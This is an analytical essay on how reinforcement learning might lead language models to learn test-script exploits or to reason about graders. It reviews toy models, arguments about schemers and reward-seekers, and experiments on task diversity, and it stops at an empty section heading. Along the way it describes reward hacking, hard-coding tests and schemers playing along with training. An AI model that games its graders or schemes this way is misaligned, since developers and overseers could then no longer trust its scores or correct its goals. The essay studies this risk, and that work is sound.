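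A commenter on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that slowness can count against a way of thinking only if it lowers reward. Reading a test script and reasoning about it might take 500 tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes). That hardly affects the score if the model is allowed 50,000 tokens, but if it is allowed only 1,000, it may not finish the task, and a stored exploit has a clear advantage.

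### Honest competence as a rival

The other general solution is learning to do the tasks honestly, which a model must do anyway if some of its training graders accept only correct work. A mechanism that models the grader is then an addition to that ability, and it gains only the points that honest work would have missed.

A rough formula shows when the addition pays. Let f be the share of tasks with an exploitable grader, and h the chance that honest work succeeds on any task. When honest work fails on an exploitable task, the grader model finds a working exploit with probability s. It also makes mistakes. On a task with a sound grader, it abandons honest work with probability e for an exploit that earns nothing. The average change in score is

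$$\Delta = f s (1-h) - (1-f)\, e\, h$$

The table uses invented values of f = 0.2, s = 0.5 and e = 0.05, and counts successes per 1,000 attempts.

| Honest success rate | Gained from exploits | Lost through mistakes | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 4 | +86 |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | +16 |
| 95% | 5 | 38 | −33 |

With these values, the grader model no longer gives a net benefit once honest work succeeds about 71 per cent of the time. It is therefore most useful on tasks that are too hard for the model being trained, and training on easier tasks could remove it.

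A model could avoid most of the losses by attempting the task honestly first and looking for an exploit only when stuck. That would bring e close to zero and leave a small gain even for a strong model. At a 95 per cent success rate, though, the gain is 5 successes in 1,000 attempts, which must also outweigh the extra weights and time. The gain is smaller still if other exploits already produce some of the same successes. If universal exploits already work on nine in ten of the flawed graders, they account for 36 of the 40 successes gained in the middle row, and a grader model can add only 4.

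Honest work may sometimes be a more complex and slower solution than modeling the grader. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses ways to train a "reporter", a network meant to translate another model's knowledge into honest answers. A reporter could instead simulate the human judge and give the answers that the human would believe. Several proposals tried to rule this out by using the fact that a human simulator would also be good at other tasks that involve predicting humans. The Center objects that if simulating the human is much simpler and faster than translating honestly, a scrambled version of the simulator, useless for those other tasks, could still be simpler and faster than the honest reporter.

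The Center presents this as a counterexample, which doesn't show how often the case arises. The case is most plausible where the truth is hard to work out and the judge's opinion is easy to predict. It is less plausible with a thorough set of unit tests, since passing them usually requires working code.

### Simplicity arguments for aiming at reward

There is an older debate about whether training favours models that aim at reward because such models are simple. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes three kinds of motivation that would do as well as possible in training:

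- Fitness-seekers want influence over how the deployed model behaves, or something that leads closely to it, such as reward.
- Schemers want what they could achieve with that influence later.
- Kludges are mixtures of narrower motivations that together produce the same behaviour.

*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* lists hard-coding test cases and flattering the user as typical parts of a kludge. A set of environment-specific exploits is a kludge in this sense. Fitness-seekers and schemers both need to work out what the grader rewards, so an argument that training favours either of them also supports a mechanism that models the grader.

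Hubinger argues that scheming should eventually be the simpler solution. He divides a model into its knowledge of the world, its method of planning and its goal, and assumes that any capable model needs much the same knowledge and planning, so only the goals differ in complexity. A model whose goal is to do what its developers want must store a description of that goal, which gets longer as the training objective becomes more complex. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, such as acquiring gold coins. It works out what training rewards whenever it needs to, so the description of its own goal stays the same length however complex the training objective is.

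This resembles the comparison between Nc and C + aN, since one quantity grows with the demands of training and the other mostly doesn't. But it is a better argument for schemers than for models that want reward for its own sake. Hubinger considers reward itself an unlikely goal because it is "quite complex to specify". It could mean the result of a mathematical function or the value stored in some piece of hardware, and neither is an obvious part of the world that the model deals with.

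*3 levels of threat obfuscation* offers the opposite intuition, that doing whatever gets treated as intended behaviour seems vaguely simpler than doing what was intended. Its author calls this reasoning superficial.

In *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, Carlsmith accepts that schemers may have simpler goals but argues that these would save very little capacity. He first estimates how many parameters a concept takes. If a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1 per cent of them for concepts as complex as honesty, and knows at least 10,000 such concepts, each takes at most about a million parameters. A schemer that could do without the concept of honesty would therefore save at most about a millionth of its capacity.

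Even that overstates the saving, because a schemer has to understand honesty and reward to play along with training. All the models in the comparison already have these concepts, so their goals differ only in which concept they point to. Carlsmith imagines a model with 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a million billion, so a 50-bit label can pick out any one of them. If each bit takes one parameter, choosing a simpler goal saves at most about 50 parameters out of a trillion.

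The same reasoning weakens Hubinger's objection to reward as a goal. If the model already has a concept of reward, pointing to it should add little more complexity than pointing to gold coins. Carlsmith adds that the concepts that matter most during training may be the easiest to turn into goals, which would favour both reward and the developers' intended goal. Otherwise, a strong preference for simplicity could give a model trained entirely on gold coins the goal of maximising hydrogen, just because that was the simplest goal available, an outcome he finds implausible.

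Carlsmith compares the small saving in parameters with the extra reasoning a schemer has to do. Before it starts on a task, a schemer has to conclude that doing well serves its own goal. If this takes ten steps in a network that performs at most 10,000 steps in sequence, it uses about 0.1 per cent of the computation. Even on the generous estimate of a million parameters, the saving is 0.0001 per cent of the total. Carlsmith thinks the extra reasoning probably matters more.

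He calls the calculation "very initial and hazy", and it compares two different resources, computation and parameters. It also assumes a network that processes each input once, with no memory. A model that writes thousands of words before answering has far more steps available, so ten steps are a much smaller share of the total. A reward-seeker would also need less of this reasoning than a schemer, because a high score is already its goal, but it would still have to work out what the grader checks.

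Hubinger agrees that extra reasoning counts against schemers but doubts that developers can rely on it. In the translation experiments he cites, the smallest networks that could fit the training data did worst on new data. He infers that developers who want models to generalise will favour simple algorithms over fast ones.

Another argument for schemers is that many different goals would lead to scheming. A commenter on *The behavioral selection model* objects that counting possibilities shows nothing unless it accounts for which ones neural networks are likely to learn. The objection also applies to exploits, where counting can instead favor a kludge of separate exploits. If 100 graders each have three different exploits, there are 3¹⁰⁰ (about 5 × 10⁴⁷) ways to choose one for each, but that doesn't make a kludge likely.

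Carlsmith also considers an argument that specialised habits work better. He imagines two people stacking bricks in a desert for a million years, one who loves the work and one who does it for a payment at the end. The one who loves it may be better at it, having developed many tastes and rules of thumb about bricks. By analogy, a model with habits suited to each grader might score better than one that reasons its way to every exploit. Carlsmith regards this as speculative, and notes that people with purely instrumental motives do well in many settings.

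### Whether the savings are large enough to matter

These savings matter only if something in training responds to them. Weight decay might, but Carlsmith is more convinced by the argument that a simpler algorithm frees parameters for other uses, which can raise the score. This requires spare capacity to be scarce. He also mentions work by Mingard and colleagues that found simpler functions more common among randomly initialised networks, though he had not looked into it in depth.

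Hubinger cites grokking as evidence that training tends to reach the same simple solution whatever happens along the way. Varma and colleagues' results support this only partly. The size of the training set largely determined whether a network ended up memorising the answers or using the rule. But a network that had already learned the rule could keep part of it with less data than an untrained network needed to learn that much.

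Carlsmith estimated the saving from a simpler goal, which is a fixed amount. Replacing exploits with a grader model saves c − a for every additional environment, so the total could in principle become large with enough environments.

Carlsmith's estimates suggest that replacing many exploits with one model of the grader would save only a small share of a large model's parameters. Suppose a language model already has all the skills it needs to cheat, so each separate exploit only has to link a cue to an action. At 50 parameters for the cue and 50 for the action, 10,000 exploits would take a million parameters, or a millionth of a trillion-parameter model. Real networks probably store such links much less compactly, and parameter count differs from the sum of squared weights. But even if each exploit took 100 times as many parameters, the whole collection would use 0.01 per cent of the model.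 Carlsmith warns that other effects, such as how early the developer stops training, could easily outweigh differences of this size. For a large model, the number of parameters the exploits need may therefore matter less than which solution reinforcement learning finds first and how quickly it strengthens that solution.

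## A mathematical model of which behaviour reinforcement learning favours

*Physics of RL* describes a small mathematical model in which two kinds of behaviour compete during training. One involves reasoning about the grader, and the other earns a high score without such reasoning. The outcome depends on how often each behaviour occurs, how well it scores, how quickly it improves and how far practice in one environment carries over to others. The model does not take the size of the weights into account.

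### Two kinds of attempt

The post's toy model divides attempts at a task into two groups: reward-seeking attempts, in which the language model thinks about how the grader will score it and acts on the answer, and all others. The post's author told a commenter that it doesn't matter whether the model thinks about what the grader wants, what will change the weights, or a number stored somewhere in memory.

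The average score in one environment is then

$$R = p\,s_r + (1-p)\,s_l$$

The propensity p is the share of attempts that are reward-seeking. The reward-seeking skill s_r is the average score of those attempts, and the local skill s_l is the average score of the rest. The post calls the second skill "local" because habits that score well in one environment may fail in another. Local skill includes both honest programming and exploits such as an early exit that fools one test script.

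Training changes all three quantities. Each has to stay between 0 and 1, so the toy model computes it from an unbounded number with an S-shaped function called a sigmoid. Call the three underlying numbers z for the propensity, x for reward-seeking skill and y for local skill. The equations below are a reconstruction from the post's verbal description, and the original may use different symbols or constants. They assume that training moves each number in the direction that raises the average score:

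$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \alpha_z\, p(1-p)(s_r - s_l)$$

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \alpha_r\, p\, s_r(1-s_r) \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = \alpha_l\, (1-p)\, s_l(1-s_l)$$

When the skill gap, s_r − s_l, is positive, training makes reward-seeking attempts more common. The factor p(1 − p) is tiny when p is close to zero, because the language model then produces hardly any reward-seeking attempts for training to reinforce. Each skill improves in proportion to how often the language model uses it, and more slowly as it nears a perfect score. The constants α, called learnabilities, set how fast each quantity responds to training.

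In a single environment, reward-seeking can win either by starting with a higher score, provided that local skill doesn't improve too fast, or by starting with an equal score and improving faster. It is unclear which kind of skill is easier to learn. One commenter suggested that thinking explicitly about reward might help a language model find effective strategies and reuse them elsewhere, but that habits suited to one context might make the best strategy there easier to notice.

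### One environment and a thousand

Suppose all learnabilities are 1 and the language model reasons about the grader in one attempt in 1,000. Those attempts succeed 60 per cent of the time and the others 20 per cent, so p = 0.001, s_r = 0.6 and s_l = 0.2. These illustrative values do not come from the post.

The initial push towards grader reasoning is 0.001 × 0.999 × 0.4, or about 0.0004. The push on local skill is 0.999 × 0.2 × 0.8, or about 0.16, which is 400 times as large. Grader reasoning would triple the success rate, but it is too rare for training to strengthen it quickly.

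Adding environments strengthens the push towards a behaviour if learning transfers between them. If each of N identical environments passes on a fraction C of its push to every other, the push in each is multiplied by 1 + C(N − 1). Suppose there are 1,000 environments, and C is 0.5 for the propensity to reason about the grader but 0 for either skill. The push towards grader reasoning is then multiplied by about 500 and rises to about 0.2, which is more than the 0.16 for local skill.

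These figures compare only the first steps of training. Local skill keeps improving after that. Once it passes 0.6, the skill gap turns negative and training makes grader reasoning rarer. The last column of the table comes from following the equations beyond the first step.

| Environments | First push towards grader reasoning | First push on local skill | What happens later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.16 | Grader reasoning stays at about 0.1% of attempts, then declines |
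| 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.16 | Grader reasoning rises to about 1.4% of attempts, then declines |
| 2,000 | 0.4 | 0.16 | Grader reasoning takes over while local skill is still about 0.3 |

With 1,000 environments, grader reasoning gets the larger initial push but still loses to local skill because it has further to go. Raising p from 0.001 to 0.5 requires z to increase by 6.9, while local skill closes the gap after y has moved by only 1.8.

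### Why rarer reasoning needs more environments

The critical number of environments is the smallest number at which grader reasoning dominates after training. In this example it is a little above 1,000. While p is small, the equations make 1/p fall at a rate close to K(s_r − s_l), where K is the multiplier from transfer. The skill gap shrinks as local skill improves, and added up over the time before it closes, it comes to about 1.86. Grader reasoning therefore takes over roughly when

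$$1.86\,K > \frac{1}{p_0}$$

where p₀ is the starting propensity. If p₀ is ten times smaller, K has to be ten times larger, which takes about ten times as many environments. Plotted on axes where each step multiplies the value by ten, this relationship is almost a straight line.

*Physics of RL* reports a nearly straight line of this kind from its own simulations. In its main example, reward-seeking starts with a higher score and transfers well, while local skills hardly transfer. The author then varied the environments by giving each one a position in an abstract space, letting learning transfer more between nearby environments, and drawing their learnabilities, starting propensities and skills at random. Three ways of spreading the environments through the space gave lines with similar slopes. The author had adjusted the scale of each space to make the results comparable, so the slopes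 are informative but the absolute numbers of environments are not.

The simulations show what follows if reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as local skill, but they provide no evidence that either condition holds in a real language model. The author calls several assumptions strong and unrealistic, and says the model isn't worth analysing much further until experiments confirm some of its features.

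### Reasoning that never occurs earns no credit

In modular addition, training supplied the right answer to every question, and the addition circuit grew for thousands of epochs while memorised answers still determined the output. In the toy model, by contrast, grader reasoning has to appear in some attempts before training can strengthen it, so if p is exactly zero, the push is also zero, however large the skill gap or the number of environments.

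The toy model also has no equivalent of weight decay. If local exploits and grader reasoning both earn full marks, the skill gap is zero and nothing in the model favours switching to grader reasoning. In modular addition, the general rule replaced memorised answers long after those answers had become perfect, but in the toy model grader reasoning has to replace the exploits while they still fail some of the time. New or repaired environments could create a gap again. The post assumes the language model trains in all environments at once, although its author also tried adding harder ones over time and thought the conclusions were much the same.

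Even if the language model comes to use grader reasoning instead of the exploits, the exploits stay in its weights. Local skill stops improving once the language model no longer uses it, but nothing in the equations reduces it. This differs from modular addition, where training removed the old circuits.

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) found that starting propensity mattered a great deal. They trained small transformers from scratch on nine million text puzzles. A key usually opens a locked chest, but sometimes jams, and a few chests open only with another tool, such as a hammer. After two failures with the key, switching tools is more likely to work. The researchers varied how often the training puzzles showed this switch, then used reinforcement learning on nine rules of the same form.

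Of 210 runs, 138 learned the switch for none of the nine rules, 53 learned it for all nine, and only 19 fell in between. When the games had shown the switch in at most one in 232 decisions after two failures, none of the 90 runs learned it. Reinforcement learning instead reduced the switch's small initial probability by between a quarter and a half, because the key kept earning rewards. The toy model doesn't predict this decline, since it works with averages and a positive skill gap always makes the better behaviour more common.

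The training algorithm compared several attempts at the same problem, and the model could learn to switch from a group of attempts only if at least one of them switched and won. The expected number of such groups, calculated before training, predicted which runs would succeed. About 10 such groups gave a 10% chance of learning to switch, 35 gave a 50% chance and 80 gave a 90% chance. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch, which none had done before. A behaviour that seems out of reach of reinforcement learning may therefore only need more training.

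The experiment supports the idea that a general skill can transfer. In one run, the transformer never tried the alternative tool on one of the rules during reinforcement learning, yet its probability of switching to that tool on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. But the number of different problems mattered less than the toy model might suggest. Showing the same 400 problems eight times instead of once raised the number of successful runs from one in ten to all ten. Those problems all came from nine very similar rules, so we can infer little from this result about training on many kinds of grader. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues also tested only small models, with up to 85 million parameters, and did not look for the circuits behind the switch.

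A language model might not need to produce the complete reasoning when reinforcement learning begins. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning could build larger steps from simple operations that pretraining had only loosely chained together. When pretraining seldom chained the operations, the larger steps never appeared reliably, even if the individual operations were just as common. By analogy, a language model that sometimes reads a test script and sometimes plans around a scoring rule might learn to combine the two. The toy model cannot represent this process because it has a single propensity for the finished behaviour.

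### Whether reward has to become the target

Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to become more common as reinforcement learning scales up, because keeping track of the grader is a reliable way to score well under almost any reward function. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that this kind of reasoning is hasty, because reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and those computations need not involve reward.

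Turner imagines an agent that earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin. When it succeeds, its computations are probably about rubbish, bins and movement, so training strengthens those. If the room were always blue, nobody would expect the agent to start pursuing blue walls. Turner sees no more reason to expect an early agent to think about reward, because it has never used reward to make a decision.

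In Turner's view, selecting for high reward also selects for anything that reliably accompanies reward, so it doesn't establish that the agent will seek reward itself. If an agent scores only when it reaches the one red object in a maze, training favours reaching red objects as strongly as seeking reward. Evolution selected animals for passing on their genes but didn't produce animals with that goal. Mathematical proofs that reinforcement learning finds the highest-reward behaviour assume that the agent tries everything often enough, which a real agent won't do.

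The same point about exploration makes p so important in the toy model. However, Turner uses a narrower definition, calling an agent a reward optimiser only if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. A language model that works out what a test script checks, as a means to some other goal, may not meet that definition but would still count as reward-seeking in *Physics of RL*.

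Flawed graders also weaken the argument based on things that accompany reward. In the maze, reaching the goal and earning the reward always coincide. But when a test script can be exploited, a language model that aims at the score can earn more reward than one that aims at the task. This is a reason to doubt that training will favour honest work, but it doesn't show that reasoning about the grader will replace separate exploits, because those can earn as much.

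Turner acknowledges that the outcome could change if an agent trains on a broad range of tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets. All of the tasks may reinforce thinking about reward, while each task-specific habit gets reinforcement only from its own task. *Physics of RL* describes this as transfer. Turner adds that broad training selects just as strongly for doing the rewarded activities, and that he had not yet analysed agents that start as pretrained language models. Pretraining probably gives such an agent a much higher starting propensity to think about reward than one that learns from nothing.

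In 2023, Turner limited the argument to policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust the probabilities of actions and include the usual ways of training language models. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum, mentions the writer Gwern's reply that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* combines the two sides of the argument. A pattern of thought gains influence to the extent that it causes behaviour that leads training to strengthen it, but its influence also depends on how likely it was to begin with. For example, a model might want a high number in the log file that records its scores. If it edits the file without affecting the reward used in training, training doesn't strengthen that desire. But if its best option is to pass the tests, doing so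 raises both the logged number and the training reward, and the desire gains influence.

The post gives a reason to expect training to favour general motives over a collection of narrow ones. Training strengthens the general motive whenever a language model has no suitable habit for a new environment but can predict what would score well. The post compares this with pretraining on text, which reinforces widely applicable patterns more often than the memory of a single passage.

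The same post describes how this could fail. If developers use only a few kinds of reward function, one narrow motive for each would be enough for a perfect score. In the toy model, 10,000 programming tasks that share one flawed test program might count as one environment, because the same exploit works in all of them. The number of different grading methods could matter more than the number of tasks.

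Developers also test language models after training and decide which to release. A strict reward-seeker might misbehave in a test that offers a high reward for bad behaviour, and the developer could then retrain it. *Physics of RL* leaves out this second round of selection. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* identifies another omitted process, in which a model might change its motives by reflecting on them.

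### Objections to the toy model

The assumption that local skills barely transfer is the easiest to doubt. A commenter on *Physics of RL* considered defining reward-seeking as whatever generalises across environments, but rejected the idea because arithmetic generalises well and has nothing to do with reward. Honest programming ability also transfers, as does a universal exploit. The toy model counts both as local skills because neither involves reasoning about the grader.

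If local skill also transferred at 0.5 in the example with 1,000 environments, the first push on it would be about 80 instead of 0.16. The push on grader reasoning would be 0.2, so the ratio would return to 400 to 1, as with a single environment, and adding more environments would no longer shift it towards grader reasoning. The prediction therefore depends on grader reasoning transferring better than the alternatives. Researchers have measured some transfer between exploits in language models trained in exploitable environments, though universal exploits could also explain it.

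The same commenter wanted the model to penalise behaviours for the resources they use. If reward-seeking works in every environment and each local skill works in only one, then reward-seeking should eventually dominate from any starting propensity, because it achieves the same performance with fewer resources. This would bring the toy model closer to grokking, since training could continue to favour reward-seeking after the exploits had reached full marks, provided the saving was large enough to affect training.

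Reward-seeking could also be at a disadvantage if, as the commenter objected, it depends heavily on local skill. The toy model assumes that the two skills develop independently. The author accepts that this is probably unrealistic and suggests a version in which improvements in local skill also raise the score of reward-seeking attempts, but not the other way round.

Linking the skills in this way makes reward-seeking more likely to win, according to the post. Suppose, in the earlier example, that grader reasoning succeeds in half of the attempts that local skill alone would have failed. With local skill at 0.2, reward-seeking attempts again succeed 60 per cent of the time, but local skill alone can now never overtake them, because any improvement in it raises both success rates. With 1,000 environments and the same transfer as before, grader reasoning takes over when local skill reaches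 about 0.45, whereas in the original version it never exceeded 1.4 per cent of attempts. Its advantage still shrinks as local skill nears perfection, as in the earlier comparison with honest work, so even a small disadvantage could then outweigh it.

Dividing attempts into two kinds is also crude. An attempt may consist mostly of an honest solution, with reasoning about the test script only in the last few lines. Prompts for programming tasks often mention tests, so some reasoning about them is ordinary good practice. A language model might also use an estimate of what the grader checks without writing it down, so a researcher who counted only visible reasoning would underestimate p. The author lists the two-way split among the simplifications that a more complex version could remove.

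### Experiments on parts of the model

*Physics of RL* doubts that existing training runs could test the model, because too many things change in them at once. It proposes simple experiments in which researchers can set or measure the skill gap, learnability and transfer. They could first train a language model to reason about graders more often, so that a modest amount of reinforcement learning would be enough to strengthen the habit.

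Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, tested something close to the first part of this proposal, although their policies were not about graders. They trained a one-billion-parameter language model to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. Alice answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, while Bob does the reverse. Afterwards, the language model chose each name about half the time. They then used reinforcement learning only on questions labelled A, rewarding correct answers regardless of which name the language model chose.

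The language model soon answered almost always as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 per cent on questions labelled A and fell from 40 per cent to zero on those labelled B, although the questions differed only in their labels. The model could still answer the questions labelled B, but training had selected the character that refused to. The researchers saw the same pattern in three other language models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

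Barzdukas and colleagues also analysed a mixture of fixed policies mathematically. With two policies, the push towards the better one has the same form as the first equation of the toy model, p(1 − p) times the difference in score, apart from a constant. Over long training, the share of every policy that scores below the best shrinks towards zero. If several policies tie for the best score and at least one other scores lower, the tied policy that was most common at the start grows relative to the others in the tie. Established exploits that already earn full marks could therefore become more common relative to rarer grader reasoning that scores no higher.

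*Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a post by the research group Geodesic, shows how training can favour a common strategy for a while even when a rarer one scores higher. In its example, honest work solves 80 per cent of tasks and a hack always succeeds. If the hack starts out rare enough, training first strengthens honest work and strengthens the hack only later, when there is still reward to gain on the tasks that honest work fails. In simulations that sample a few attempts at a time, as real training does, runs from the same starting point can end up with different strategies.

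These results support the part of the toy model in which training selects among existing behaviours. They do not test learnability, because the policies that Barzdukas and colleagues analysed stay fixed, and their experiment started with each character at about 50 per cent, whereas the toy model was built to explain rare reasoning.

*Physics of RL* also asks whether training in a single environment would follow a roughly S-shaped curve. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives such a curve for a case in which the answers have stopped improving and only the choice of reasoning strategy still changes. But over a limited range of training, a simpler curve that is linear in the logarithm of compute closely approximates the same process. An S-shaped curve would therefore be weak evidence for the toy model.

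A stronger test would increase the number of environments and check whether grader reasoning can then become dominant from a lower starting propensity. The post proposes this experiment, but nobody appears to have published one for reasoning about graders.

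## How many tasks it takes before a network learns a shared solution

In settings simpler than reasoning about graders, researchers have varied the number of training tasks and measured when a network stops relying on those particular tasks and learns a solution that works on new ones. The switch took from a few thousand to roughly 100,000 tasks, depending on the kind of task and the network.

### A threshold in linear regression

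In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on small prediction tasks. Each task has its own hidden list of eight numbers, the vector w. A prompt contains up to 16 examples, each with eight inputs x and a target y, which equals the weighted sum w·x plus random noise. The network has to predict each target from the examples before it. Every training prompt uses one of M fixed vectors, and the researchers varied M.

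A network can do well in two ways. It can store all M vectors and average them, giving more weight to those that fit the examples so far:

$$\hat{w}_{\text{list}} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w^{(i)}, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \big(y_j - w^{(i)}\!\cdot x_j\big)^2\Big)$$

Here σ² is the variance of the noise. Or it can use ridge regression, which works out w from the examples alone and needs no list:

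$$\hat{w}_{\text{ridge}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

The rows of X are the inputs seen so far, y holds their targets and I is the identity matrix. Using the list gives the lowest possible error on the training tasks, while ridge regression gives the lowest error on new vectors drawn from the same distribution. The researchers could calculate both methods' predictions exactly and compare the network's with each.

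With up to about 64 tasks, the network behaved as if it used the list, and it did badly on new vectors. With more tasks, its predictions moved gradually towards ridge regression. To test which solution further training favoured, the researchers doubled the number of prompts per task. Below a threshold of between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, the extra training moved the network's predictions towards those the list would give. Above the threshold, they moved towards ridge regression, even though using the list would still have given a lower training error. The threshold was the same with larger batches as with longer training.

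A smaller network had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Well below it, the network first approached ridge regression and then turned back towards the list. Up to 1,024 tasks, the time before it turned back grew roughly as the number of tasks to the power 0.47, so four times as many tasks about doubled it. Above the threshold, the network kept approaching ridge regression even when trained four times as long, and it progressed much like a network that received a new vector in every prompt.

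The number of tasks therefore determined which solution the network learned. Above the threshold, the network moved toward the rule throughout training, while below it, the network moved from something like the rule to a stored list. In neither case did a rule replace a stored list late in training. If exploits behave similarly, a model trained in enough varied environments might learn to model graders without first learning separate exploits.

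Raventós and colleagues tested whether the network was only storing a blurred version of the list. On new tasks, the network beat the list strategy even when they gave that strategy the best possible amount of blurring. They also compared weights and found that networks trained on many tasks ended up in the same low-loss region as networks trained on unlimited tasks. Large loss barriers separated that region from networks trained on fewer than 8,192 tasks. This makes it more likely that the two groups learned different solutions, but the researchers did not identify the circuits.

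The threshold roughly doubled each time the researchers doubled the length of the hidden vector, from 8 to 16 to 32. More weight decay lowered the threshold but also reduced accuracy somewhat. Making the small network wider or deeper raised it, presumably because a network with more capacity can store a longer list, though extra width had no effect on the larger network. The threshold resembles the critical dataset size in modular addition, except that here the memorised solution fits the training tasks better than the rule does.

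### Agents trained on different numbers of game levels

Reinforcement learning agents also need a surprising number of tasks before they stop memorising. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) built CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs past obstacles to reach a coin, its only reward, at the far end of a level. A program generates the levels, so the researchers could train agents on as few as 100 levels or on an unlimited supply, then test them on levels they had never played. Every agent had the same amount of practice.

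The table gives scores out of 100 for two image-processing networks, a small one with three layers and a deeper one.

| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
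| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

The deeper network had almost closed the gap by 8,000 levels, while the small one still had a noticeable gap at 16,000. This is the opposite of the regression result, where more capacity raised the number of tasks required. Extra capacity makes a list easier to store, but in a visual game it may help even more with recognising obstacles. It is hard to predict which effect would be larger for a language model that faces many graders.

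The number of tasks needed depends as much on the game as on the network. In a maze game where the agent sees only its surroundings, agents trained on 16,000 mazes scored 99 on those mazes and 87 on new ones. The gap closed only at about 128,000 training mazes.

In a harder version of CoinRun, with several coins scattered over platforms, agents trained on 100 levels averaged 14.0 points on those levels. With 1,600 levels the training score fell to 10.4, as one would expect if each level had to be learned separately. But it then rose again, reaching 15.2 with 409,600 levels, and the score on new levels was the same. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to the mix of easy and hard levels, which lets an agent learn skills on some levels that help it on others. A shared skill can therefore produce higher scores than memorisation even on the training tasks. Similarly, a model that learns to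 model graders might find exploits in environments where it would otherwise have found none.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the work to 16 games, known as Procgen. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. In a variation, the agents always met the levels in the same order. They became competent on the first several levels of most games, but shuffling the order showed that they had learned almost nothing about how to play.

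Within each of these games, every level has the same goal and scoring rule. The counts measure how many layouts an agent must see to learn the game, which may be very different from how many scoring rules a model must see to learn to work out scoring rules. They also come from comparing agents after training, so they don't show whether an agent memorised levels first and replaced those memories later.

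### When a general solution gives way to a memorised one

In the regression experiment, the list had a lower training error than the general solution. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found that a network can lose a general solution even when that solution solves the whole training task.

The researchers gave a transformer eight labelled pictures of handwritten characters and a ninth to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the transformer could find a match and copy its label. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the transformer could instead memorise the labels. The researchers then tested copying alone by assigning new labels at random, and memory alone by making sure none of the eight pictures matched the ninth.

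Copying appeared first, then faded as memory slowly took over, while the training loss kept falling. Copying had looked permanent in an earlier study with the same settings because that study stopped after 500,000 steps, before copying peaked. Singh's group ran most experiments for 50 million steps.

Training on more characters made copying peak higher and fade more slowly. The researchers compared two training sets of 256,000 pictures, one with 12,800 characters in 20 versions each and one with 1,600 characters in 160 versions each. Adding layers to the network made no consistent difference. A penalty on large weights could keep copying from fading.

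When some characters were moderately more common than others, copying peaked much later and faded slowly, and a network whose training stopped early could use both strategies. When a few characters dominated the training data, copying never appeared. A language model trained mostly on a few common graders might likewise store exploits for those and, at best, reason about the rare ones.

### The trade-off between fit and complexity

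A simple calculation shows why longer training can favour the memorised solution. Suppose that memorising lowers the loss by δ on each training example compared with the general rule, but is more complex by an amount K. If complexity only gives the simpler rule a head start, memorising catches up after n examples, where

$$n\,\delta = K$$

The advantage in fit grows with every example while the head start is fixed, so any positive δ is eventually enough to overcome it.

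More tasks delay the change from the rule to memorising in two ways. K grows because there is more to memorise. δ usually shrinks as well, because a long list of stored tasks contains something close to almost any new one, so knowing the exact list helps less. Suppose memorising adds 10 units of complexity per task and the rule has a complexity of 1,000. With 200 tasks, K is 1,000, and if δ is 0.1, memorising catches up after 10,000 examples. With 1,000 tasks, K is 9,000, and if δ has fallen to 0.01, memorising catches up after 900,000 examples. Five times as many tasks delay the change by a factor of 90. With fewer than 100 tasks, memorising is both simpler and more accurate, so it has the advantage from the start.

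Weight decay changes the result because it penalises complexity at every step. If the penalty per example is λK, the condition becomes

$$n\,(\delta - \lambda K) = K$$

Memorising never catches up if δ is smaller than λK. With λ = 0.00001, the network in the example still switches to memorising at 200 tasks, after about 11,000 examples, but at 1,000 tasks it never does. So a lasting penalty produces a threshold in the number of tasks, and a stronger penalty lowers it. Both results agree with the regression experiment, and the effect of the penalty also agrees with the experiment on handwritten characters.

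The agreement is incomplete because Raventós and colleagues found a threshold even without weight decay. They suspect that some other feature of training penalizes complexity. Their networks might also have reverted after much longer training. The researchers note that every run was finite and that the learning rate fell towards the end, which makes late changes less likely.

For exploits, δ is the extra score that a tailored exploit earns over reasoning about the grader. A model that predicts 2 per cent of its graders incorrectly scores slightly lower than one with a reliable exploit for each. If the set of environments stays fixed, enough training could therefore turn grader-modelling back into separate exploits.

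### Environment counts for language models

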